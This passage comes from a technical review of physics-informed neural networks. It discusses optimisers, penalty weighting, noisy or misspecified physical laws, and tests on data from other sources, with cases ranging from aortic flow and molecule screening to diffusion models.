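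*PDE-aware Optimizer for Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes this problem from one in which the gradients agree in direction but one is so much longer that training largely ignores the other. *Enhancing Stability of Physics-Informed Neural Network Training Through Saddle-Point Reformulation* (2025) compares gradient lengths on a Poisson problem, using an optimiser designed to balance the terms. The gradient of the equation penalty was on average 3,542 times as long as that of the boundary penalty during the first 10,000 iterations, and 16,600 times as long during the third 10,000.

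Gradient surgery changes the step's direction so that it lowers both terms. In the example, moving against (1, 1) works because its dot product with each gradient is positive: 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1 and 1 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 1. However, common optimisers such as Adam then rescale the step separately for each parameter. If the optimiser triples the first component, the step becomes (3, 1), its dot product with the penalty's gradient is −1, and the penalty rises. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) finds this effect in optimisers based on momentum, adaptive scaling and curvature. It proposes correcting the final step instead of the gradient, which removed the conflict in every setting it tested.

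### Progress with second-order optimisers

Second-order optimisers use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. For the loss ½(a² + 900b²), Newton's method divides the slope in a by 1 and the slope in b by 900, and reaches the minimum in one step. Quasi-Newton methods, including L-BFGS, estimate the curvature from successive gradients, which takes less computing time than calculating it in full.

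These methods have become a serious alternative to Adam for training with equation penalties. In *Towards solving General Relativity with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a quasi-Newton method called self-scaled Broyden converged considerably faster than Adam and reached much higher accuracy. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) analyses convergence for Newton and Gauss–Newton training, but only for linear equations and networks with one very wide hidden layer, so the analysis does not cover turbulent flow.

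The gains vary between problems. *Warped Numerical Calabi-Yau Metrics* (2026), a study of geometries used in string theory, switched a small network from Adam to L-BFGS after 30 passes through the data. Each pass then took 20 seconds instead of 5, and the loss barely improved. In *Soliton Profiles in 1D* (2026), four training procedures all reached small losses on an equation for solitary waves, but the accuracy of the solutions depended strongly on the family of optimiser. *From Non-Convex Self-Concordant Regularization to Scalable Quasi-Newton Training of PINNs* (2026) identifies a remaining weakness. The curvature can be nearly zero or negative in some directions, so dividing by it gives a poor step.

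In *PINNeval*, von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026) criticise benchmarks that change one part of the training procedure and leave the rest at outdated defaults. They give the example of a published rule for choosing collocation points. Its developers combined it with a scheme for balancing the loss terms and, in some of the code, with 64-bit precision, so the reported improvement could have come from any of the three. The *PINNeval* paper also recommends reporting running time as well as iterations, because one quasi-Newton step can take much longer than one step of Adam.

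### A quantum wave with a noisy start

Better optimisation cannot repair wrong data. Bajaj, McLennan and colleagues (2022), in *Recipes for when Physics Fails*, trained networks on the nonlinear Schrödinger equation for a complex-valued wave h:

i ∂h/∂t + ½ ∂²h/∂x² + |h|²h = 0

The network received 50 values of the initial wave, 50 times at which the solution had to match at the two edges of the region, and 20,000 collocation points. When Bajaj and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the initial values of the wave, which had a peak height of 2, the mean squared error of the solution rose from 0.0105 to 0.0289. The network fitted the noise in the initial values, and the equation carried the resulting error forward in time.

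The equation conserves the integral of |h|² over space, and Bajaj and colleagues penalized any change in it. The integral then varied less, but the solution was no more accurate. Any exact solution already conserves this integral, so the penalty added little information. The penalty also restricted only changes in the integral, not its value. If the initial wave were 5% too high everywhere, an integral that stayed about 10% too large would incur no penalty.

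Another penalty based on a true rule did much more damage. Bajaj and colleagues divided the region at x = 0, fitted a separate network to each half, and penalised differences in value and slope at the join. Even with perfect initial data, the error was 0.2745, or 26 times that of the single network. The wave peaks at x = 0, where a small mistake in the slope spreads into both halves. Dividing the region into three parts moved the joins away from the peak and gave a much better solution.

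Cleaning the initial data before training worked. Bajaj and colleagues replaced the noisy initial values with a smooth curve fitted by Gaussian process regression, which assumes that neighbouring points have similar values and estimates from the data how much of the scatter is noise. On the Schrödinger equation, this brought the error almost back to its level with perfect data.

They repeated the experiment on Burgers' equation with more noise. The extra penalty in this table requires a transformed version of the solution to obey the heat equation.

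| Initial data and training | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Perfect data | 0.0116 |
| Noisy data | 0.1982 |
| Noisy data, extra penalty | 0.1125 |
| Noisy data, three regions and extra penalty | 0.0329 |
| Smoothed data | 0.0384 |
| Smoothed data, using 41 selected points | 0.0080 |

Bajaj and colleagues conclude that physical penalties do not make the networks robust, but on this equation one combination of penalties did slightly better than ordinary smoothing. The lowest error in the table is below the error for perfect data, which suggests that chance differences between training runs affect these figures.

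Smoothing worked here because the errors were independent from point to point and the true wave was smooth. It would not remove a constant bias, such as a rainfall record that is too high everywhere. It can also erase real detail. In a two-dimensional version of Burgers' equation, smoothing cut the error from 0.044 to 0.00053 but blurred the shock front. The result also depends on how smooth the true curve is assumed to be. A very flexible curve fitted the noisy Schrödinger data almost perfectly, but its error on held-out points was four times that of the standard choice.

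### Fictitious forces in an elastic bar

The opposite situation is an accurate measurement combined with an incomplete equation. Rowan, Maute and Doostan (2025), in *Physics-informed solution reconstruction in elasticity and heat transfer*, study how a model fills in the space between a few sensors when its equation cannot reproduce their readings. Their main example is a stretched bar of length 1 with both ends fixed. In suitable units, its displacement w under a distributed force b satisfies

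d²w/dx² + b = 0

Suppose an engineer wrongly assumes there is no force. The equation then requires w to be zero everywhere, but a sensor at the midpoint measures a displacement v. Making the curve pass through the measurement has the same effect as adding a force that does not exist, which Rowan and colleagues call a constraint force.

The shape of this force depends on how the engineer writes the physics loss. Minimising the squared residual ½∫(d²w/dx²)² dx spreads the force along the bar in a triangle and gives, for the left half,

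w = v(3x − 4x³)

Minimising the bar's energy ½∫(dw/dx)² dx concentrates the force at the sensor and gives w = 2vx, with a kink in the middle. A quarter of the way along the bar, the first method gives a displacement of 0.69v and the second gives 0.5v, compared with 0.75v if the real force were uniform. Both losses give the same answer when the equation is right, so the engineer won't see that the choice matters until the equation conflicts with the data.

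Data penalties also create constraint forces, and their weights are hard to interpret. In this problem, the data term's weight has units of force squared divided by length cubed, so its size does not measure how much physics is missing.

Rowan and colleagues propose adding a force of a chosen shape at each sensor, solving for the strengths that reproduce the measurements, and adjusting the unknown parts of the equation until the total added force is as small as possible. They tested this on a bar with a true force of 100 sin(2πx) and five measurements. With an assumed force of the form ε sin(2πx), the method recovered ε = 99.99 and needed almost no added force. With ε sin(πx), which has the wrong shape, ε fell almost to zero and the total added force, measured as half the integral of its square, was 2,500. The true force has the same value by this measure, so the assumed form accounted for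 essentially none of it.

The added force is in physical units, and its shape suggests what the equation lacks. Faulty sensor readings would also produce a constraint force, so the force cannot show whether the equation or the measurement is at fault. The method therefore needs a realistic tolerance for noise.

### A weight sweep for colliding copper

The third kind of harm occurs when the law is right and training runs smoothly but the penalty is weighted too heavily. A Richtmyer–Meshkov instability forms when a shock wave crosses an uneven boundary between two materials and turns small bumps into long jets. It can ruin the fuel capsules in fusion experiments. In *Using Conservation Laws to Infer Deep Learning Model Accuracy of Richtmyer-Meshkov Instabilities* (2022), Jekel, Sterbentz and colleagues simulated 1,626 impacts between copper blocks at 2 km/s, varying the corrugations on the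 target's surface. Their networks predicted density and velocity across the whole simulated region from the time and three numbers describing the surface.

The penalty was the size of the residual of the continuity equation, which expresses local conservation of mass:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρv) = 0

Here ρ is density and v is velocity. The table gives the mean absolute error on the 10% of simulations held out from training.

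| Penalty weight | Error | Change from no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005584 | – |
| 0.0001 | 0.005537 | −0.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.005746 | +2.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.005927 | +6.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.006209 | +11.2% |

At a weight of 0.001, the penalty reduced the continuity violation by a factor of more than 100. Images of the predicted density looked much the same for all weights up to 0.01 and noticeably worse at 0.1. The measured error, however, was already slightly higher at 0.001. Jekel and colleagues report only one error for each weight, so the smallest differences may be due to chance, but the steady rise from 0.0001 upwards probably is not.

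Still larger weights made the networks predict zero density and zero velocity everywhere. That prediction satisfies the continuity equation perfectly, just as the frozen pendulum conserves energy.

The moderate losses of accuracy are harder to explain, since the simulated copper conserves mass. The penalty may have been slightly misspecified because it estimated spatial derivatives from neighbouring grid points, and such estimates are poor where density jumps across a shock or a surface. Even the correct fields would then have had a positive penalty, and a heavy penalty weight would have favoured blurrier fields.

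The continuity violation also did not help identify bad predictions. Its correlation with the error was 0.08 without the penalty and −0.06 with it. In training without a penalty, the violation fell for about the first 150 passes through the data and then rose, while the predictions kept improving.

Jekel and colleagues also measured how much the total mass in the scene varied over time. The penalty had little effect on this variation, although it had a large effect on the local violations. Local surpluses and deficits can cancel when summed, so the total may have contained little of the local error even without the penalty. The variation in total mass correlated weakly with the error (0.2).

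### Dark matter and the fit to the training data

A poorer fit to the training data does not by itself show that a weight is too large. In the pendulum analysis, f minimised E + λP and g minimised E + μP with a larger weight μ, and it followed that P(g) ≤ P(f). Since f is the best function at the smaller weight,

E(f) + λP(f) ≤ E(g) + λP(g) ≤ E(g) + λP(f)

and therefore E(f) ≤ E(g). If training finds the best solution, a heavier penalty can never improve the fit to the training data. Only data held out of training can show whether the model has improved.

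In *Cosmo-SPINN*, Mishra, Tolley and Cerardi (2026) studied fuzzy dark matter, a hypothetical form of dark matter made of particles so light that they behave as waves on the scale of galaxies. Its motion follows a Schrödinger equation coupled to an equation for gravity. Mishra and colleagues trained a network to predict the state of a simulated region of the universe at a chosen time, using 159 of the simulation's 796 snapshots. They penalized violations of these equations at random times throughout the same period, including times between the training snapshots.

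The penalty lowered the residual almost tenfold, while the residual of a network trained only on data hardly changed. A larger weight on the penalty reduced both the residual and the error on the test snapshots, but noticeably worsened the fit to the training snapshots. Mishra and colleagues chose a small weight as a compromise. The larger weight would have been better if the only aim were to predict the missing snapshots, because the small weight's closer fit to the training snapshots was partly overfitting.

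All the snapshots came from one simulation, and the test times were interspersed with the training times, so this comparison doesn't show which penalty weight would be best for a later period or a different starting state. When the network was trained on several starting states and tested on new ones, it reproduced the large structures but not the fine detail.

The two terms were imbalanced partly because the data term covered a fifth of the snapshots, while the penalty covered the whole period. In a second task, where a network added detail to coarse simulations, both terms covered the same moments, and Mishra and colleagues did not need the extra reduction in weight.

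### Setting the weight

A sensible first step is to express every term in comparable units by dividing each error by its expected size. Let σ be the typical error of the measurements and δ the typical error of the law. For the measurement of 10 and the law's value of 12, the loss becomes

(y − 10)²/σ² + (y − 12)²/δ²

This is equivalent to a penalty weight of σ²/δ², the best value found earlier for noisy measurements and an inexact law. The size of δ is often a guess, but it is easier to guess how many millimetres of water a mass balance might be off by than to guess a weight that has no physical meaning.

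Gradual introduction lets the network fit the data before the penalty becomes strong. Mishra and colleagues trained on data alone for 250 passes and then used a multiplier

α(t) = 0.02 × min(1, t/1000)

which rises for 1,000 passes and then stays at 0.02. Jekel and colleagues suggest a similar schedule for the copper networks but did not try it. An extreme version adds the penalty only after ordinary training has finished. A schedule can help training avoid a bad solution such as empty space, but the final loss is the same as without the schedule, so it cannot compensate for a wrong law or an excessive final weight. It also differs from curriculum training, which changes the difficulty of the equation and leaves its weight alone.

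Adaptive methods recalculate the weights during training. A common rule sets λ to the length of the data error's gradient divided by the length of the penalty's gradient. If these lengths are 0.5 and 50, λ is 0.01, which gives the two terms equal influence on the parameters. The rule corrects for differences in the gradients' size but not their direction, and it gives a false law as much influence as a true one. Mishra and colleagues used this rule and still had to multiply the resulting λ by at most 0.02 to keep a good fit to the training snapshots.

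When the law is exact, an augmented Lagrangian method can enforce it closely without an enormous weight. It adds a term proportional to the residual itself, with a multiplier m that changes after each round of training. In the one-number example, the loss is

(y − 10)² + m(y − 12) + (y − 12)²

and after each round m increases by 2(y − 12). Setting the derivative to zero gives y = 11 − m/4.

| Round | m | Output y | Distance from the law's value, 12 |
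|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −3 | 11.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −3.5 | 11.875 | 0.125 |

An ordinary penalty with a weight of 1 would leave the output at 11. Here the output's distance from the value the law requires halves in every round, although the weight on the squared residual never changes. Keeping the weight fixed avoids the ill-conditioning that very large weights cause. *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2022) compares a constrained method called PECANN with ordinary penalties, and the related *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes* reports errors several orders of magnitude smaller than those of existing physics-informed networks on benchmark equations. Those equations are known to be correct. If the law is wrong and the true value in the example is 10, the same procedure drives the output steadily away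 from it. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* notes that constrained methods often train better than simple penalties but do not guarantee that the finished model obeys the law on new inputs.

Whichever method sets the weight, the final choice should be based on data that resemble the conditions of use. The copper networks were least accurate at the corners of the range of surface shapes, and a random tenth of the simulations contains few such cases. Holding out the most finely corrugated surfaces would test extrapolation more directly and could change the ranking of the weights, as testing in a warmer climate did for the cloud emulators. Each weight also needs several training runs, because random initialization can easily produce differences of 1 or 3%, like those at the top of the copper table.

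## Aortic blood flow and molecule screening: tests on data from other sources

Testing a model on a random tenth of its dataset doesn't show how it performs on data that someone else collected, which is often what matters in medicine and chemistry. For example, a network trained on simulated healthy arteries may have to make predictions about a diseased one, and a network trained on ordinary drug-like molecules may be needed to screen much more unusual ones.

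### Predicting blood flow from the shape of an aorta

The aorta is the large artery that carries blood away from the heart. Its flow depends strongly on its shape, and an accurate simulation for a single patient takes a lot of computing time. In *Synthetic Dataset Generation, Physical Consistency and Active Learning for Shape-Informed Surrogate Modeling*, Romor, Schussnig and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the flow from the shape. They simulated 5,000 artificial aortas with the proportions of healthy ones and discarded those whose simulations failed or produced unrealistic flows. They trained the networks on 4,560 of the remaining 4,660 and tested them on the other 100.

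All the aortas share one mesh of 16,125 points, stretched to fit each shape. For each point, the network receives the position, the distance and direction to the vessel's centreline, and how far along the vessel the point lies. It also receives the blood's velocity at the inlet, at the outlets and at the wall, where the blood is still. It predicts the velocity everywhere inside the vessel at the moment in the heartbeat when flow is strongest.

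The median error on the test shapes was about 2%. The largest errors, up to about 20%, occurred where the descending aorta narrowed.

### A penalty that needs the solved flow

The penalty comes from the Navier–Stokes equations, which express conservation of momentum and mass in a fluid. With velocity u and pressure p, they have the form

∂u/∂t + C(u) + ∇p = 0 and ∇·u = 0

where C(u) stands for two effects, the transport of momentum by the flow and friction within the blood. The network predicts velocity at a single moment, so its output contains neither the pressure nor the rate of change ∂u/∂t. Romor and colleagues take both from the simulation. If u* and p* are the simulated values, then ∂u*/∂t + ∇p* = −C(u*), and the momentum residual becomes

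C(u) − C(u*)

The penalty is the squared size of this difference, together with the mass residual, scaled to be comparable with the relative data error. The penalty weight is 1.

The penalty therefore has the same target as the labels and adds no new information about the flow, but it weights errors differently. Because C contains derivatives of the velocity, a fine ripple in the prediction adds more to the penalty than a broad error of the same height. As a check, Romor and colleagues computed the velocity in one aorta by minimising the penalty alone, without a network, and the result was within 2% of the simulated flow.

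### Adding the penalty during training or afterwards

With 50 training aortas, a penalty applied throughout training made the networks slightly but consistently more accurate. With 500, networks trained with and without it were almost equally accurate. Each training step took three to five times as long with the penalty, although Romor and colleagues had not yet optimised their code.

The penalty was more useful in fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. Romor and colleagues froze their best network and used the penalty alone to train a small second network to correct the first network's velocities inside the vessel. After 10 passes through the training data, the error on the test shapes was lower than after 100 passes of fine-tuning on the data error.

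| Fine-tuning | Passes | Average time per step (seconds) | Total time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 10 | 1.06 | 12.38 |
| Data only | 100 | 0.59 | 14.84 |

The penalty saved 17% of the time, much less than the difference in passes suggests. Dividing the total times by the times per step gives about 42,000 steps with the penalty and 91,000 without, so a pass evidently contained more steps with the penalty. Romor and colleagues think the residual helps to correct physical inconsistencies that remain after ordinary training. This fits the penalty's emphasis on fine detail, since a network that already has the broad flow right has mostly fine errors left.

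In *Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators*, Zhang and Liang (2026) instead trained networks first on equation penalties alone, using inputs without calculated solutions, and then on solved cases without any penalty. For Burgers' equation, this reduced the error from 0.1317 to 0.0452 with 1,000 solved cases and from 0.0480 to 0.0224 with 10,000. They also tried five ways of combining the two losses or moving gradually from one to the other, and none did better than training on data alone.

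Here the penalty supplied new information because it covered up to 50,000 unsolved inputs. The first stage increased training time on Burgers' equation by up to 40%, and the data-only networks were trained without this extra time. For a two-dimensional fluid, the physics stage reduced the error by 10% on familiar starting flows and by 12 to 14% on unfamiliar ones.

A simplified linear model shows why the starting point can matter even after long training on data. As in the earlier example of an ill-conditioned loss, each step of size η multiplies the error in one direction of the parameters by 1 − ηs, where s measures how strongly the labels constrain that direction. After 500 steps, less than 1% of the original error remains if ηs is 0.01, but 95% remains if ηs is 0.0001. Training on the physics first can remove errors that later training on the labels would barely reduce, but a misspecified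 law can introduce errors in the same directions, and these would also persist.

Both studies kept the penalty and the data error in separate stages, although in opposite orders. Neither compared the two orders.

In *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations*, Medvedev, Armbruster and colleagues (2026) adapted a model pretrained on many fluid simulations to Poisson's equation. The solved examples all had sources shaped like smooth blobs, while the shifted test used spirals, stripes, checkerboards and other patterns. Unlike the aorta penalty, theirs could be applied to unsolved cases during fine-tuning, so they generated new patterns of these unfamiliar kinds and penalised the equation's residual on them.

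With only one solved example, this was the only method that predicted the unfamiliar cases well. Its advantage stopped growing as Medvedev and colleagues added solved examples, probably because these all contained blobs and began to outweigh the other patterns. The penalty covered the same families of patterns as the test, so this is another case of a penalty helping where the modeller knew which inputs to expect.

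### Aortas from other collections

Romor and colleagues tested their aorta network on two datasets from other sources. One contained synthetic aortas modelled on patients with coarctation, a narrowing of the aorta. The other came from the Vascular Model Repository, a public collection of vessel shapes and blood flow simulations.

| Aortas | Median error in velocity |
|---|---|
| Test shapes from the training collection | about 2% |
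| Coarctation | 69% |
| Vascular Model Repository | 183% |

Predicting no flow would give an error of 100% on this measure, so the network did worse than that on the typical repository aorta.

Romor and colleagues blame the limited range of training shapes rather than the type of network. The repository aortas did lie far from the training shapes, but the test included only one network, so it cannot rule out that another design would have done better. The results also depend on where each vessel's ends are cut and how well the common mesh fits the vessel.

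The test does not show whether a penalty would have helped, because Romor and colleagues did not compare networks with and without it on these shapes from other sources. They also could not have applied their penalty to shapes without a solved flow, where extra guidance would be most valuable. To address this second limit, they suggest a network that predicts both pressure and velocity over the whole heartbeat. It would supply every term in the equations, so computing the residual would not require a simulation.

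### Neck arteries and capillaries

Two other studies of blood flow did compare networks with and without penalties. Suk, Alblas and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed graph neural networks for flow field estimation in carotid arteries*, trained networks on MRI measurements of blood velocity in 282 neck arteries. They then tested the networks on shapes of the same arteries from another type of MRI scan, which shows the vessel but not the flow. They compared a standard network with a symmetric one, whose predicted flow rotates with the artery. Lower values are better in both columns of results.

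| Network | Penalty | Mass residual | Distance from measured flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| Standard | Yes | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Symmetric | No | 11.6 | 24.3 |
| Symmetric | Yes | 7.8 | 24.5 |

The penalty reduced the mass residual by about a third in both networks, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Symmetry alone reduced the residual almost as much as the penalty. The test data differed only mildly from the training data, because the second scan showed the same people's arteries.

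The penalty on momentum was also misspecified. It measures the size of

ρ(u·∇)u − μ∇²u

where ρ is density and μ is viscosity, and leaves out the pressure gradient and the change over time. In steady flow through a straight tube, the first term is zero and the pressure gradient balances friction, so the correct flow has a positive penalty. A velocity that is the same everywhere has a penalty of zero, and it conserves mass too. When Suk and colleagues let the penalties dominate the loss, their network predicted the average velocity at every point, much as the heavily penalised copper networks predicted empty space.

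In *Physics-Informed Learning of Microvascular Flow Models using Graph Neural Networks*, Botta, Vitullo and colleagues (2025) studied networks of very small blood vessels. They penalised violations of conservation of mass at each junction and of the law that relates flow through a vessel to the pressure drop along it. The penalised neural network had a slightly lower pressure error than one trained only on data (2.20% instead of 2.46%), but a slightly higher velocity error (18.5% instead of 17.7%).

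These differences are no larger than the spread between repeated runs of the penalised network. The penalties also may not explain them, because pressure had 90% of the weight in the penalised network's data error and 50% in the other network's.

Botta and colleagues trained on vessel networks with 25 to 40 inlets and tested on others with up to 100. Accuracy remained stable with and without penalties. They also applied the penalised models to realistic reconstructions of vessels in the mouse brain, with up to 154,466 junctions, and found pressure errors of 6 to 10%. They gave the models the correct pressure at up to 0.9% of the junctions, mostly in the larger vessels. They did not test the unpenalised models on these reconstructions, so the experiment cannot show whether the penalties helped with the transfer.

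### The residual as a warning of error

A penalty's residual might show which predictions to distrust, even if the penalty does not improve the model. On the 100 familiar test aortas, the residual was largest for the predictions with the largest errors. But calculating Romor and colleagues' penalty residual requires the simulated flow, and anyone who has that can calculate the error directly. To warn of a bad prediction for a new patient, a residual would have to depend only on the prediction and known inputs.

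Zhang and Liang calculated residuals of that kind for Burgers' equation. Two versions of the residual had rank correlations of 0.66 and 0.72 with the prediction error, where 1 would mean that the residual and the error rank the cases in the same order.

The link is easiest to see for a linear equation, Au = f. If a prediction differs from the true solution by e, its residual is

A(u + e) − f = Ae

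A nonzero residual therefore proves there is an error, but the size of the residual depends on both the shape and the size of the error. An error for which Ae = 0, like the ripple that moved with the flow in the convection example, produces a residual of zero.

For nonlinear equations, the residual gives a good estimate of the error only near the true solution. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) estimates the correction a prediction needs by, in effect, dividing the residual by the equation's local slope. For example, the equation u² − 4 = 0 has a solution at u = 2. A prediction of 2.1 has a residual of 0.41 and a slope of 4.2, so the estimated correction is −0.098, close to the correct value of −0.1. A prediction of 5 has a residual of 21 and a slope of 10, so the estimated correction is −2.1, while the correct value is −3.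 Errors of 69% or 183%, like those on the outside aortas, may well be too large for this method.

The reference solution usually comes from a numerical approximation, so it can have a residual too, and ignoring that residual can make an accurate prediction look worse than it is. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) therefore subtracts the reference's squared residual from the prediction's. If the residual is 0.04 for the reference and 0.05 for the prediction, the part that indicates an error in the prediction is √(0.05² − 0.04²) = 0.03.

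*Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) turns residuals into statistical error bars with guaranteed coverage, without needing any solved cases. The guarantee applies to the residual, not to the predicted quantity.

Large residuals are also a poor basis for choosing additional training cases. Romor and colleagues started with 100 training aortas and added the 100 whose predictions had the largest residuals. The average test error rose by 5.9 percentage points, whereas adding 100 randomly chosen aortas reduced it by about 1 point. The selected aortas were mostly unusual shapes, so training on them did little to help the network predict the others. On Burgers' equation, Zhang and Liang found that no residual-based selection gave a lower average error than random selection.

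### Judging whether a molecule can be made

Programs that design drugs can propose molecules much faster than chemists can make them, and many of the proposals are impractical. In *Physics-Aware Auxiliary Losses Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization of a GNN Synthesizability Filter*, Bisht and Agarwal (2026) trained a graph network to classify molecules as easy or hard to make. The network treats atoms as points and bonds as links between them.

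They tested two additions to the training loss. The first trains the network to predict the Bertz index, a number that summarises how complex a molecule's structure is. The second penalises the network for predicting that strained molecules are easy to make. These molecules store energy because their bonds are forced out of their lowest-energy arrangement, and they are usually hard to make.

Bisht and Agarwal pre-registered the main experiment, recording their criteria for success before they ran it. At least one addition had to improve accuracy on molecules from another source, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, while reducing accuracy on familiar molecules by no more than 0.01. They had already done an exploratory run, so the pre-registration covers the confirmatory experiment but not the original idea.

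The network was trained on drug-like molecules from two databases and tested on 5,026 natural products from a third. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the network ranks a random easy molecule above a random hard one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Training loss | AUC on natural products | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
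|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.9774 | – | – |
| With complexity | 0.9834 | 0.0060 | 0.0023 to 0.0102 |
| With strain | 0.9805 | 0.0032 | 0.0008 to 0.0052 |
| With both | 0.9840 | 0.0066 | 0.0038 to 0.0093 |

All three versions met the criterion. Using both additions gave the highest average, closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score, and beat the ordinary network in all five runs. Each addition alone beat it in four. Complexity helped more than strain and accounted for most of the combined gain. The combination averaged only 0.0006 higher than complexity alone and beat it in only three of the five runs, so the experiment does not establish that adding strain to complexity helps.

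On molecules like those in the training set, all four versions scored between 0.9948 and 0.9965. As with the cloud emulators, a test on such data alone would not have shown the benefit.

In the exploratory run, by contrast, strain appeared to lower the score by 0.0125, complexity seemed to have no effect, and only the combination seemed to help. Bisht and Agarwal had not controlled the network's random starting parameters in that run, and the pattern disappeared when they controlled them and repeated the experiment five times. They note that five runs are still few for a reliable confidence interval.

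### Auxiliary tasks and penalties on broken laws

The two additions work in different ways. With p as the predicted probability that a molecule is easy to make, the full loss is

loss = classification error + 0.5 × (error in predicted complexity) + 0.1 × average of (p × strain)

Predicting complexity is an auxiliary task, an extra prediction that the network makes only during training. It uses the same internal description of the molecule as the main task, in the hope that a description that also captures complexity will work better on unfamiliar molecules.

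No physical law connects the network's two outputs, so it could predict complexity perfectly and still classify every molecule as easy. A conservation penalty, by contrast, acts on the outputs of interest, such as the water tank's outflow and storage change. The gain from the complexity task is therefore evidence that learning related tasks together helps, but it provides little evidence about whether penalising violations of a physical law improves extrapolation.

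The strain term is closer to a physical-law penalty, since it acts directly on the network's verdict. It is still a rule of thumb, because some highly strained molecules, such as cubane, can be made. At the weight that Bisht and Agarwal used, clear labels can usually override it. For a molecule labelled easy, with strain s, the classification error and penalty add up to

−ln p + 0.1sp

With the penalty, the best value of p is still 1 for s up to 10. Above 10, the best value is 10/s, so a molecule with a strain of 20 would get a probability of 0.5 despite its label. If the label is right, this is over-regularisation. The strain term, the closest match to a physical-law penalty in this study, gave the smallest gain of the three versions.

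The labels also limit the conclusion because they came from the SAScore, a formula that rates molecules by how rare their fragments are and how complex their structure is, rather than from attempts to make the molecules. Complexity is part of that formula, so the auxiliary task may have helped partly by teaching the network part of what determines the labels. SCScore, a separate method trained on records of chemical reactions, reached an AUC of only 0.656 against the same labels. The network's AUC of 0.984 therefore measures agreement with one formula on unfamiliar molecules, and chemists might judge many of them differently.

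## Generative models: physical laws when many outcomes are possible

The networks in the earlier cases return one prediction for each input, and a penalty can act on that prediction directly. A generative model produces varied samples, such as many possible flows through a block of sandstone or many videos from the same opening image. Each finished sample should obey the law, but the network's output during training is often not a finished sample.

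### From noise to a sample

A diffusion model learns by removing noise. During training, a program mixes a real example x₀ with random noise ε,

xₜ = αx₀ + σε

and the network estimates x₀ from the mixture xₜ. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the real example, at noise levels from slight to overwhelming. To generate a new sample, the program follows these steps:

1. It starts with pure noise.
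2. The network estimates the clean sample.
3. The program moves part of the way towards that estimate, which leaves slightly less noise.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, often 20 to 100 times, until no noise remains.

At a noisy stage, many examples could have produced the same mixture. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. As the noise decreases, fewer examples fit the mixture, and the average approaches a single example.

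### When a correct average breaks the law

Suppose the data consist of two equally common points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both obey the law x² + y² = 1. If a noisy sample is equally likely to have come from either point, the best estimate of the original is their average, (0.5, 0.5). The average gives x² + y² = 0.5, so the residual is −0.5 and the squared penalty is 0.25, even though the network gave the best estimate.

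A penalty on this estimate pulls it away from the correct value. With a penalty weight of 1, the combined loss is lowest at about (0.66, 0.66). With a very large weight, the estimate moves to (0.71, 0.71), which lies on the circle but matches neither data point.

The mismatch, called Jensen's gap, is the difference between a law's residual at the average outcome and the average of the residuals over all outcomes. If every outcome obeys the law, the average of the residuals is zero. For the circle, the size of the gap equals the mean squared distance of the outcomes from their average, here 0.5. The gap therefore shrinks to zero as the noise is removed and only one outcome remains possible.

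If every possible outcome obeys a linear law, their average does too, but the average can break a nonlinear law. Suppose two 1 kg balls move along a line, and it is equally likely that their velocities are 1 and 3 m/s or 3 and 1 m/s. The total momentum is 4 kg m/s in both cases, and the average velocities, 2 and 2 m/s, give the same total. The kinetic energy is 5 joules in both cases, but the average velocities give only 4 joules. A momentum penalty is therefore zero for the correct average, while an energy penalty is positive. Averaging also preserves simple limits. For example, the average of fractions between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1.

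### Energy conservation in three-body motion

Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Generating Physical Dynamics under Priors*, choose the form of the penalty according to the law:

- For a linear law, they apply the residual directly to the network's estimate.
- For a law that multiplies two unknown quantities, they can take one of them from the real example, which makes the law linear in the other.
- For a convex law, one whose graph curves upwards, they also use the estimate directly, arguing that the gap shrinks as the noise clears.
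- For other nonlinear laws, they split the formula into simpler parts or train a second output to predict the nonlinear quantities.

The circle law is convex, so their third rule does not remove the conflict at noisy stages.

They tested the energy law on three bodies moving under gravity. The direct penalty measured how much the total energy of the estimated motion varied over time. The alternative split the energy into squared velocities and inverse distances between bodies, and compared each with its value in the real example. The trajectory and velocity errors in the table measure how far the generated motion departs from a simulation started from the generated state.

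| Training | Trajectory error | Velocity error | Energy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.56 | 2.66 | 3.89 |
| Direct energy penalty | 2.60 | 2.64 | 4.22 |
| Separate parts of the energy | 1.61 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The direct penalty raised the energy error by 8%, but this increase may be due to chance, because the energy error of the model without a penalty had a spread of 0.72 in the main experiment. The split version reduced the energy error by 87%.

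Avoiding Jensen's gap may explain only part of that improvement. If a velocity is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the best estimate of the velocity is 2, but the estimate whose square best matches the squared velocities is √5, or about 2.24, so the two targets still conflict somewhat. Like the energy term in the Lagrangian pendulum network, the split penalty also needs real examples, so it cannot guide the model where there are none.

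Zhou and colleagues used the linear momentum law for five particles joined by springs. This reduced the momentum error by 93% and the energy error by 30%, but the error in the motion by only 2%. Penalties for three differential equations reduced the residuals of generated samples by just 3 to 4%. The generated samples covered the same kinds of motion and flow as the training data, so these experiments do not test extrapolation.

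### How a strong penalty can reduce variety

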